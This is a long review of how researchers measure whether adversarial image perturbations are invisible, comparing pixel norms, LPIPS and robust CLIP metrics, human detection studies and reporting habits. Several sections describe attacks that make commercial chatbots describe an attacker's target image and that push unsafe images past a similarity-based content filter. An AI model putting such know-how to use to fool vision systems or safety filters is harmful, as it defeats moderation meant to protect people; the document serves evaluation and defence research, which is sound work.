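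Other comparisons in the study avoid this problem. In the cat picture, people noticed changes to 288 randomly scattered red values at a median of 62 levels, but noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. At the same strength, the two patterns have the same size under every pixel norm, so no choice of norm can explain the gap. In the panda picture, a change to a square of 101 × 101 pixels became noticeable at 6 levels and a change to the whole picture at 9.5, although the whole-picture change has a larger norm at any given strength. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

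The usual budget of 8 levels can include visible changes and exclude invisible ones. People noticed the FGSM pattern on the panda at 4 levels. On the cat, they did not notice a change to a small central rectangle until 35 levels, but Inception V3 classified the cat as a lynx from 20 levels on.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether people notice attacks more often when the average LPIPS distance is larger. Participants saw the two images in each pair one after the other, for one second each with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the images were the same or different. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is the false-alarm rate. The table shows how often they called attacked pairs different for five of the attacks.

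| Attack (limits) | Smallest limit | Middle limit | Largest limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ (2, 4, 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (600, 1,200, 2,400 on the 0–255 scale) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Recolouring (0.03, 0.06, 0.12) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

PPGD and LPA, the team's own attacks, limit the LPIPS distance. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet features, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack. The correlation was almost as high with ResNet-50 features, and even features from an untrained network gave a higher correlation than the L2 norm.

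The two results are compatible because they test different things. A correlation between averages can be high even when a metric has no consistent threshold. Suppose people notice attack P 10%, 30% and 50% of the time at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and attack Q 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. The correlation between distance and detection rate is 0.96, although Q is more visible than P at each distance. Averages also hide differences between the individual images that people see.

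The two studies also used different patterns. Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks can all alter most of the picture, whereas Sen and colleagues included dots and small squares, on which any measure that averages over the image will do badly. Viewing conditions probably matter as well, since changes are harder to spot when each image appears for one second with a blank in between than when the observer can switch back and forth freely.

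The biggest difference between the two studies is in the deep features. Sen and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer of Inception V3 rather than with LPIPS. The FGSM and PGD patterns were designed to fool that same network, so this distance was, unsurprisingly, large for those patterns before people noticed anything. On the macaw image, the distance at which people noticed a change was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red dots. LPIPS compares several layers, position by position, and Laidlaw and colleagues computed it on AlexNet while attacking other classifiers. Sen and colleagues published their behavioural data, so running LPIPS on their barely noticeable images would be an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement is due to the choice of features.

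For now, LPIPS looks reasonable for ranking groups of whole-image attacks by visibility. Neither study supports using it, or any of the other metrics, to certify that a particular image looks unchanged.

### Attacking the metric

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* measured how easily an attacker can fool each metric on BAPPS examples where people had been unanimous. In each example, PGD perturbed the distorted patch that was closer to the reference until the metric rated the other patch as closer. The perturbation was limited to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4 levels in an 8-bit image. A one-pixel attack needed only the metric's output, not its weights. The table covers only examples where the metric had originally agreed with people.

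| Metric | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error (L2) | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

Of these metrics, LPIPS agrees best with people on ordinary distortions, but it is among the easiest to fool. The PGD changes that flipped the AlexNet version's choice averaged only 1.3 levels (root mean square). The researchers checked by eye that the changes were hard to see and did not repeat the human test, but changes this small are unlikely to overturn a choice that people made unanimously.

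These attacks make an image score as further from the reference than it should. Passing off a visible change as small instead requires a perturbation that the metric scores too low. An attack that uses LPIPS as its fidelity loss favours such perturbations, so a low final LPIPS shows that the optimiser worked but is not independent evidence about appearance.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results hint at this. PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people noticed 9% of the PPGD images and 27% of the LPA images. LPA was also the stronger attack, with a success rate of 98.4% compared with PPGD's 68.6% on a classifier trained to resist it. PPGD may not have used its full LPIPS allowance, which would explain part of the gap, but the shared limit still did not make the two attacks equally visible.

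The remedy is to judge the attack with a measure that it did not optimise. Shirian and colleagues' capped L1 attacks meet this condition because the search did not use LPIPS. Swapping one version of LPIPS for another is a weaker check, because an attack on one version can also fool the other. When *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* ran 20 steps of PGD against the AlexNet version on a selected set of 2,726 examples, the resulting images also flipped 35% of the VGG version's correct judgements, 24% of those by DISTS, 21% of those by SSIM and 8% of those by squared error. People are better judges than any of these metrics, so the survey of artists is the most convincing part of the evidence for Glaze.

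*R-LPIPS* maximised the LPIPS distance while changing each pixel by at most 13 levels. For nearly all of the photos tested, the distance passed 0.5, which the paper treats as the point where people can see a difference. It concludes that LPIPS was fooled, since it considers such changes nearly imperceptible. This is doubtful, because people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of L∞ attacks at only 8 levels, so a large distance at 13 levels may be partly correct. The 0.5 threshold is also questionable, because it comes from the same study, where people noticed only 9% or 27% of the images limited to that distance.

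### Metrics built on robust encoders

One response is to train the metric on attacked images. *R-LPIPS* does this by relearning the weights wⱼ while PGD perturbs one of the two distorted patches. An 8-level attack on that patch lowered ordinary LPIPS's agreement score, averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS, from 69.8% to 59.9%. The retrained version's score fell slightly less, from 69.2% to 62.4%.

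Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, replaced the metric's network with CLIP encoders fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA at a budget of 4 levels. Their metric is the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings, with no training on human judgements. They tested its agreement with people on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a set of larger synthetic images that differ in ways such as pose, viewpoint and the number of objects. Their attack perturbs the reference image by up to 4 levels, over 100 steps, to reverse the metric's choice.

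| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |

DreamSim combines three encoders and was fine-tuned on NIGHTS. LipSim is a network designed to limit how much a small change in its input can change its output, and the table lists its most robust version. The CLIP encoders in the table are convolutional networks, which generally did better here than Vision Transformers of similar size.

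Robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did for captions in LLaVA, but here it improved agreement with people by 3 to 7 points for every encoder design tested. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features that mean nothing to people and keeps those related to shape and content. After light fine-tuning on NIGHTS, the FARE encoder reached 95.3% on clean images, close to DreamSim, and 85.6% under attack.

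The results on BAPPS are much weaker. Random choices would agree with people half of the time, so 26.8% agreement means the attack still reversed most of the metric's correct choices. The table also casts doubt on the earlier robustness figures for R-LPIPS, whose accuracy fell to 7.0% at half the budget used in its own paper. The two tests differ in which image they perturb and how they score agreement, but a gap this large suggests the original attack was weak.

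Croce and colleagues also tested the metrics in a content filter, which gives a new image the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection. An attacker with the encoder's weights moved unsafe images towards the embeddings of safe ones, with a budget of 8 levels. Plain CLIP's accuracy on unsafe images fell from 91.6% to 4.2% and DreamSim's from 95.6% to 5.4%, while the FARE version's fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. A robust encoder is the better metric for filtering, search and copyright checks, where the aim is to recognise a picture despite tampering.

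A metric trained to ignore changes of up to 4 levels is the wrong tool for measuring stealth, because it ignores them whether or not anyone can see them. People noticed the FGSM pattern on the panda at 4 levels. Plain CLIP has the opposite fault when the attack is on CLIP. An untargeted attack lowers CLIP's similarity score directly, so the score would indicate a huge difference between two pictures that may look the same.

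## Whether people notice the perturbations

Published studies have tested visibility directly by showing the images to people, and their results vary widely. At a budget of 8 levels, observers in one study spotted over 80% of the attacked images, while observers in another spotted 27%. The results differ partly because of the images and partly because of how each study asked the question and counted the answers.

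### Ways to ask

When a study shows one image at a time and asks whether someone has modified it, the answers depend on how ready each person is to say yes. Some researchers instead ask for a rating, which also records how sure the person is.

Other studies show observers the clean and attacked versions side by side and require them to pick the attacked one. An observer who sees no difference will be right half the time, and a tendency to suspect an attack doesn't improve the score, because exactly one of the two images is attacked.

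Studies also differ in how much they warn people that images may have been altered. Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study as "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and offered a leaderboard for the best scorers. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, gave their 127 participants a hint by asking whether they knew what an adversarial example was before showing them any pictures.

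### Hits, false alarms and d′

A detection rate means little without the rate at which people flag clean images. If observers flag 42% of both attacked and clean images, they are guessing, but if they flag 42% of attacked images and only 10% of clean ones, they can evidently see some of the perturbations.

Signal detection theory puts a number on this. In its simplest model, every image gives the viewer some impression that something is wrong, and the viewer flags the image when that impression passes a personal threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the average impressions from attacked and clean images, in standard deviations:

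d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, z is −0.20 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.08. In the table, the hit rate stays at 42% and only the false-alarm rate varies. The last column shows the accuracy observers with that d′ could reach on an even mix of clean and attacked images if they set their threshold well.

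| Clean images flagged | d′ | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 63% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 71% |
| 2% | 1.85 | 82% |

The same 42% can therefore describe people who see nothing or people who see quite a lot. Modelling impressions as normal curves of equal spread is a simplification, but it is much better than comparing raw hit rates.

### Bird photos with small budgets

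In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka showed each of 330 participants 50 images, made up of one clean and four attacked versions of each of ten 224 × 224 pixel bird photos. The attacks targeted one of two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121.

People almost always missed changes of 1 level, but they flagged a majority of images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. The table shows these results alongside the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The robust version was the most accurate under 8-level attacks among those the researchers trained on attacked images.

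| Budget (levels) | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Human observers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.7% | 53.2% | – |
| 1 | 0.15% | 44.0% | Almost always missed it |
| 2 | 0.0% | 35.3% | Did poorly |
| 4 | 0.0% | 20.9% | Flagged a majority |
| 8 | 0.0% | 5.6% | Flagged over 80% |

Against the standard classifier, the attack succeeded on nearly every image with perturbations people barely noticed. DenseNet-121 did no better, with accuracy falling from 76.9% to 0.05% at 1 level. Raising the perturbation from 1 level to 8 gains the attacker almost nothing and makes the change easy to see, which is a good reason to test attacks on undefended models at 1 or 2 levels. The same probably applies to an ordinary CLIP encoder, which VEAttack largely defeated at 2 levels.

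To push the robust model's accuracy down to 5.6%, the attacker needs a budget at which most warned observers notice the perturbation. Accuracy under attack may therefore understate the value of robust training, since it also forces the attacker to make visible changes. Robust training also lowers accuracy on clean photos by 20 points.

Redgrave and Czajka go further and argue that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most failures at 8 levels, but their study doesn't establish this. Its participants had seen an example of an 8-level perturbation and were looking for more, whereas an operator who sees a wrong label has many other explanations to consider.

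### A lower detection rate at the same budget

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* introduces M-Attack-V2, which computes perturbations on several CLIP encoders and uses them against commercial chatbots whose weights the attacker does not have. In its main human study, participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one. The table also shows how often the attack made two of the chatbots, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, describe the attacker's target picture.

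| Budget (levels) | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ | Success on Gemini 3.8 Flash | Success on Grok 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 69% | 98% |
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 94% | 100% |

The paper concludes from the 42% figure that 58% of the attacked images pass a human check even when people are looking for perturbations. That is true of these participants, but they were very cautious about flagging images. They almost never flagged a clean one, and so they missed many attacked ones. With the same ability to see perturbations and a more balanced threshold, they would have caught about 82% of the attacked images while flagging 18% of the clean ones. A moderation team that considers a missed attack worse than a second look at a clean image would choose a threshold like that, or a lower one.

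At 8 levels, the balanced threshold catches only about 67% of perturbed images and wrongly flags 33% of clean ones. The smaller budget therefore makes the attack much harder to see. It barely reduces attack success against Grok 4.7 but lowers it by 25 points against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Participants also flagged more clean images in the 8-level study than in the 16-level one. People begin to doubt ordinary photos when the attacked images are subtle, because there are no obvious changes for comparison. This is another reason to measure false alarms within each study instead of borrowing a figure from another.

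### Why the two studies differ

At 8 levels, people detected over 80% of the altered bird photos and 27.4% of the M-Attack-V2 images. Different thresholds for calling an image altered could explain the whole gap only if the people judging birds had flagged about 48% of the clean photos, which would lower d′ for the birds to 0.88, the same as for M-Attack-V2. The bird paper plots the rate for clean photos but doesn't discuss it. A rate that high is unlikely, because people almost always missed 1-level changes, and a clean photo can hardly look more suspicious than the same photo with a 1-level change. If they flagged 10% of the clean photos, d′ for the birds was about 2.1, more than twice the figure for M-Attack-V2.

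Training probably accounts for a good part of the rest. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants a 1-level example as well as the 8-level one, to demonstrate how subtle a change could be. The M-Attack-V2 study describes no such examples. The bird study also repeated its photos, so a participant who had seen a smooth version of a bird could recognise a grainy one. Four out of five of its images were attacked, compared with half in the M-Attack-V2 study. People who keep finding perturbations tend to expect more of them, which raises both hits and false alarms.

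The images and attacks differ too. Bird photographs often have blurred backgrounds, and noise is easy to see on a smooth area. M-Attack-V2 uses images from a 2017 competition set with more varied subjects. Its perturbations at 8 levels are not especially small, with a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 levels, but their pattern may be less conspicuous than the noise from an attack on a single classifier. The method averages gradients over many crops, and successful perturbations tend to contain faint shapes from the target image.

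A third study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), perturbs photos of faces so that image generators cannot easily learn a person's likeness. At a budget of 4 levels, participants performed at chance, whereas people flagged a majority of the bird photos at the same budget. This is surprising because people are so good at reading faces, so the kind of perturbation may matter more here than the subject.

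Sample size is a weaker explanation. The bird study collected 3,300 judgements at each budget. The M-Attack-V2 study averaged results over ten groups of users and didn't report the group size, but the standard deviation between groups was only 1.6 points at 8 levels. If each group had been one person judging 25 attacked images, chance would have produced a spread of about 9 points. The groups must have been fairly large, or the reported spread measures something else. Either way, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 80% and 27%.

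Testing both sets of images with one protocol would show how much of the gap comes from the attacks. Until then, no single detection rate applies to a perturbation of 8 levels. Laidlaw and colleagues' result, 39% noticed with 4.1% false alarms, gives a d′ of about 1.5 by the same formula, between the other two.

### Showing that two sets of images look alike

The usual statistical tests can't show that a perturbation is invisible, because they only measure whether the data are inconsistent with there being no difference between the original and perturbed images. If the data are consistent with no difference, there may be none, or the study may have been too small to find one.

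Suppose a study asks people to rate images for realness, and attacked images score 0.5 points lower than real ones, with a standard error of 0.3. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of a full point. A much larger study of another attack might find a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, which is clearly significant but too small to matter for most purposes. A researcher who relied on significance would call the first attack invisible and the second visible, even though the first has the larger estimated gap.

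An equivalence test avoids this by setting in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible. Fazlija and colleagues chose 0.2 points on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They used two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that real images score more than 0.2 above attacked ones and one of the hypothesis that they score more than 0.2 below. The attack passes only if the tests reject both hypotheses. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. In the example, the attack passes in the large study, where the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and fails in the small one.

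A small or careless study makes it harder to claim invisibility with this method, but easier with the ordinary test. This matters for surveys such as the one by Panebianco et al., which found that a black-box attack called SimBA-DCT, at a budget of about 13 levels, produced a distribution of scores very similar to that of unaltered images. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large a difference the survey could have missed. Respondents also differed by background, and one group gave higher scores to every kind of image, including the unaltered ones. Without the unaltered images as a baseline, that habit would have looked like an effect of the attacks.

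### Six attacks without a pixel budget

Fazlija and colleagues applied the test in SCOOTER to six attacks on a robust ResNet-50. Three recolour the picture, and the other three use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to alter or redraw it. Each participant rated 50 real photos and 50 attacked images from one attack.

The study required participants to read digits in colour-vision plates, pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs, and pass most of six attention checks hidden among the images. Of 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 provided usable ratings. The screening matters because people who click at random give real and attacked images the same average score, which makes any attack look imperceptible.

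| Attack | Type | Classifier fooled | Rating of real photos | Rating of attacked images | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

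No attack came close to passing the equivalence test, since the smallest gap is more than five times the margin of 0.2. Failing the test does not by itself prove that people can see a difference, because a small study would fail too, but gaps of one to three points on a five-point scale leave little doubt that they can.

The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the most visible, and the one that fooled it least often was the least visible. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the model does not correlate with invisibility. However, their data show a rank correlation of 0.71 between success rate and rating gap, which suggests a trade-off, although six attacks are too few to be confident. More sophisticated methods were not reliably less visible. SemAdv, the simplest attack, which shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, was less visible than DiffAttack,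 which adjusts the picture inside a diffusion model.

Real photos scored lower when they appeared among images from AdvPP or ACA, probably because subtler attacks made people doubt all the images, as in the M-Attack-V2 study. Participants also took about 8 seconds per image in those two experiments, compared with 6 or 7 in the others. The average score for real photos ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 across experiments, a spread more than twice the margin, so attacks can be compared only by the gap between real and attacked images within each experiment.

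The ±0.2 margin is open to question because it reflects how much scores vary between groups of raters, rather than how much change a viewer would care about. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters for each of the first three attacks and measured how much the average score for real photos varied between groups. In the most variable case it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, which ±0.2 is just wide enough to cover. An average can also hide a few obviously modified images. If people rated 5% of an attack's images "definitely modified" and the rest exactly like real photos, the average would drop by only about 0.15, and the attack would still count as equivalent in a large enough study.

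### A chatbot as a stand-in for people

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215 in participant payments. Having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every image costs about $5, so Fazlija and colleagues tried that too, with the same scale and similar instructions. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photos. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from each of SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Because it consistently detected only four of the six attacks, Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a preliminary check.

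GPT-4o distinguished AdvPP images from real photos better than the AdvPP result suggests. Its average rating was 1.81 for real photos and 0.50 for AdvPP images, a gap of 1.31, slightly larger than the human gap of 1.11. But it placed most AdvPP images on the "real" side of the scale, so judging it by the gap, as for human raters, would make better use of its answers. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may well do better.

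Ordinary image metrics did worse. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them with the human ratings, image by image. The most consistent was TOPIQ, whose rank correlation with the ratings rarely reached 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

### What small panels can establish

Many attack papers rely on a few observers, often colleagues. *IAP* is one of the better examples. Its attack changes only a patch covering 14% of the picture, places the patch where texture will hide it and keeps each pixel's base colour. *IAP* compares this attack with MPGD, a PGD attack confined to a patch of the same size, with a budget of 16 levels.

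All 28 participants had a machine-learning background, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Each judged 20 image pairs, ten from each attack. They could answer that the left image was adversarial, the right image was adversarial, both looked clean, or both looked adversarial. They correctly identified the attacked image in 4.2% of IAP pairs and 94.5% of MPGD pairs.

Variation between 28 people could not plausibly produce a difference of 90 points, so the study is strong evidence that IAP is far less visible than MPGD. The claim that IAP is invisible is harder to support, because observers could answer "both look clean". Someone with a faint suspicion about the left image will probably choose that option, whereas someone forced to pick a side would go with the suspicion and might be right more than half of the time. The MPGD pairs make this worse, since a subtle patch looks clean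 after several obvious ones. The study also had no pairs in which both images were clean, so it did not measure how often people see a patch that isn't there.

People who know adversarial examples recognise the speckle that PGD leaves, but they may be no better than anyone else at noticing a slightly brightened patch of foliage. A photo retoucher might be more likely to notice it. The experts' failure to spot a change therefore does not show that everyone would miss it, and even if they had spotted one, the public might not have.

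Small panels can rank attacks by visibility, but the ranking should not be read as a detection rate. In a second study of M-Attack-V2, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16 levels. They were told that exactly half were perturbed, although all 40 were, and had to pick the 20 most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 30% of those from the original M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick half, these four figures must average 50% however visible the attacks are. The 32% figure therefore indicates that M-Attack-V2 was less conspicuous than AnyAttack, but it doesn't measure how many of its images people would notice on their own.

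The ranking is still informative. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA both change images by a root-mean-square of about 15 levels, yet people picked AnyAttack's images far more often. At the other end of the ranking, the paper concludes that M-Attack-V2's slightly larger changes make no difference to visibility, since 32% is so close to 30%. But the study had ten people, whose individual results varied by 8 to 10 points, so it could easily have missed a true difference of nearly 10 points.

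If ten observers each look at one image and none of them sees the change, up to 26% of people might still see it, at 95% confidence. With 28 observers who all miss it, the limit is about 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit below 1%.

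## How claims of stealth go wrong, and what to report instead

Many attack papers don't test their images on even a small panel of observers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as measures of imperceptibility and adds that researchers "sometimes" run human studies too. Without observers, a claim of imperceptibility depends on the perturbation budget or the metrics, and some common reporting habits make both look like stronger evidence than they are. An extra sentence or a few lines of code would fix most of these habits.

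### Inferring invisibility from the budget

Two recent papers on defending CLIP treat the attack budget as a guarantee that the perturbation is invisible. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, write that the budget "ensures imperceptibility to human vision". Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, require the perturbation to be imperceptible to humans and express that requirement as a norm bound.

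The accuracy of a claim of stealth depends on the size of the budget. Deng and colleagues report their main results for 1 level, a change that observers of the bird photos almost always missed. Kim and Um highlight a strong attack that uses 4 levels, at which the same observers flagged most of the images.

The error does not affect the defence results. Under the 4-level attack, Kim and Um's method kept 80.6% accuracy on a set of object photos, compared with 26.3% for an earlier defence called TTC. Those figures would be the same if every perturbation were obvious. The error does harm when a later paper cites the budget as proof of stealth, which is a real risk because papers in this field often copy their norms from earlier ones.

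### Showing a few chosen pictures

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called IAU-FOA on 1,000 pairs of source and target images, with a budget of 16 levels. It measures image quality on three of them. IAU-FOA had the best PSNR and SSIM of six attacks on all three pictures, averaging 30.9 dB and 0.769. The next best, COA, averaged 30.1 dB and 0.702. The paper says it did not assess quality over the full set, a caveat that many papers with similar figures omit.

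Three pictures are too few to support a 0.8 dB gap in PSNR between IAU-FOA and COA. IAU-FOA's PSNR varied by 2.7 dB across the three, and the picture with the highest PSNR (32.5 dB) had the lowest SSIM (0.729). COA is also a poor benchmark for image quality, because it succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs against six commercial chatbots, compared with 75.0% for IAU-FOA. The images for all 1,000 pairs already existed, so measuring their quality would have taken little extra work.

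How stealthy an attack looks can depend more on which images are shown than on the attack itself. At 16 levels, the SSIM of the RAID images averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best three of 20 such images would average about 0.81 and the worst three about 0.45. Picking the displayed images at random, and saying so, removes the problem. Printing the worst image as well is better still.

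### Averages and the visible tenth

Averaging over every image avoids selective display but can still hide a group of badly altered ones. Suppose two attacks each produce 100 images with an average LPIPS distance of 0.067. Attack A gives every image that distance, while Attack B gives 90 images a distance of 0.03 and the other ten 0.40, the RAID average at 32 levels.

| Statistic | Attack A | Attack B |
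| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Median | 0.067 | 0.03 |
| 95th percentile | 0.067 | 0.40 |

The means are identical, and the median makes B look better. But if someone posts ten of B's images, picked at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one is from the tenth with visible changes.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the same mean as in this example for their 8-level attack. For every combination of model and question set, the worst image had a distance of at least 0.226. They deserve credit for reporting these maximums, but a maximum describes only one image. A 95th percentile would show how many others come close.

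Shirian and colleagues use medians for perturbation size because a few extreme images would otherwise dominate the comparison. A median is sensible for describing a typical perturbation, but it is less suited to a claim of stealth, because the attack is most likely to be noticed in those extreme images.

### Which images enter the average

Many papers measure distance only on successful attacks, which makes a weak attack seem to change images very little if it succeeds only on easy ones. Comparing two attacks on the images where both succeed avoids this. Shirian and colleagues did so for their capped L1 attacks, and the table shows the result beside the ordinary comparison.

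| Attack | Fall in median LPIPS, each version's own successes | Median fall in LPIPS, images both versions beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD | 0.0106 | 0.0105 |
| SLIDE | 0.0025 | 0.0019 |
| FMN | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |

The choice of images made no difference for APGD, but for the other two attacks the improvement is about a quarter smaller on the shared images. Some of that reduction may arise because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians, but the cap lowered the distance either way.

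Including images that the attack left unaltered also lowers the average visible change. About 6% of the images that Khanmohammadi and colleagues stored were identical to the clean files. They report the average largest change with and without these images, but only one average for LPIPS, 0.067. If that figure includes a similar share of unaltered images, the average for altered ones is about 0.071. The difference is small here, but it would be large for an attack that often leaves images unaltered.

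Reports should also count success and visibility together, because an attacker wants images that both fool the model and escape notice. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, observers missed 58% of M-Attack-V2's images at a budget of 16 levels and 72.6% at 8 levels. Suppose 90% of the 16-level images and 70% of the 8-level images fooled a chatbot. Then between 48% and 58% would do both at 16 levels, and between 42.6% and 70% at 8 levels, so the separate rates wouldn't show which budget is better for the attacker. Recording both outcomes for each image would give the exact figures.

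### The size at which people see the picture

Attack code usually works on small images. Jia and colleagues resize their photos to 224 × 224 pixels, and Eddoubi and colleagues crop squares of 256 × 256. People may see the result as a thumbnail, in a printed figure or across a whole screen.

If software shrinks a 224-pixel image to a 56-pixel thumbnail by averaging each 4 × 4 block, independent random changes of 8 levels mostly cancel, leaving about 2 levels, while a smooth tint of 8 levels remains unchanged. A thumbnail test therefore favours attacks that add noise over attacks that shift colour.

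Figures in papers also tend to hide perturbations, because the images are small. If seven pictures share a row on a page seven inches wide, each is at most an inch wide. Viewed from 16 inches away, the finest pattern a 224-pixel image can hold then has about 31 cycles per degree. When the image fills the height of a monitor, the same pattern has about 4 cycles per degree, where the eye sees it best. Readers can judge a perturbation better by zooming in on the original file, which is a good reason for authors to release it.

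The clean image in these comparisons is also much smaller than the original photo. A 12-megapixel phone photo loses 99.6% of its pixels when reduced to 224 × 224. Anyone who has the original would notice the missing detail long before any perturbation. Metrics and human studies don't measure this loss because they compare the attacked image with the reduced clean copy. A claim of stealth should therefore state the size at which observers saw the images, the kind of screen they used, and whether they could zoom in.

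### Different limits in one comparison

Jia and colleagues cap six of their seven rival attacks at 16 levels. The seventh, AdvDiffVLM, uses an image generator and keeps its original settings, which have no such cap. It succeeded on 15.9% of pairs against the commercial chatbots. Jia and colleagues disclose the mismatch, which probably doesn't favor their method, IAU-FOA. AdvDiffVLM had lower average PSNR and SSIM than IAU-FOA on the three displayed pictures, so it seems to have changed those images more, yet it succeeded less often. Reporting distances for the full set would show whether it also changed the other images more.

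When two attack settings change at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a drop in accuracy. Kim and Um compare a weak attack, with one step and a budget of 1 level, with a strong one, with 100 steps and a budget of 4 levels. TTC's accuracy fell from 78.8% under the weak attack to 26.3% under the strong one, while their own method's fell only from 82.0% to 80.6%. Both defences faced the same attacks, so the ranking is fair. But the comparison doesn't show whether TTC's accuracy fell because of the larger changes or the longer search. An attack with 100 steps and a budget of 1 level would help to separate the two.

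### Three papers that claim less

Some recent papers are much more careful. Eddoubi and colleagues point out in the current version of *RAID* that a norm bound alone doesn't measure how much an image is distorted. They also measured LPIPS and SSIM, but they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible and instead describe the 16-level and 32-level images as "bounded, worst-case perturbations". The introduction still says that attackers can make "often imperceptible" modifications, a general remark that a hurried reader could easily mistake for a description of the dataset.

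Khanmohammadi and colleagues "make no claim of invisibility" for their perturbations, which were about as large as a slight crop when measured by LPIPS. Shirian and colleagues claim only lower measured distortion, and add that their results are consistent with less conspicuous changes. That wording seems fair for a cap that cuts the largest change from 117 levels to 4.

None of these papers' main results depends on the changes being invisible. *RAID* tests detectors, Khanmohammadi and colleagues study whether software can rely on a model's confidence, and Shirian and colleagues study how L1 attacks spread their changes. An attack paper that presents stealth as its main advantage can't drop the claim without losing that advantage, so it needs better evidence of stealth.

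### A ladder of claims

A claim about stealth should be no stronger than the test behind it. The table lists four claims, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The change is bounded | The norm and the budget in levels, checked on the saved files |
| The measured distance is low | Metrics that the attack did not optimise, over all images, with a 95th percentile, beside harmless changes measured with the same code |
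| Forewarned observers do not detect it | Attacked and clean images in one study, a margin set in advance, and the viewing conditions |
| People do not notice it in ordinary use | Unwarned people doing something else, few attacked images, and a comparison group that sees only clean ones |

The first two claims can be checked by computation alone, but the third needs an equivalence test like the one in SCOOTER, for which Fazlija and colleagues collected more than 30,000 human ratings.

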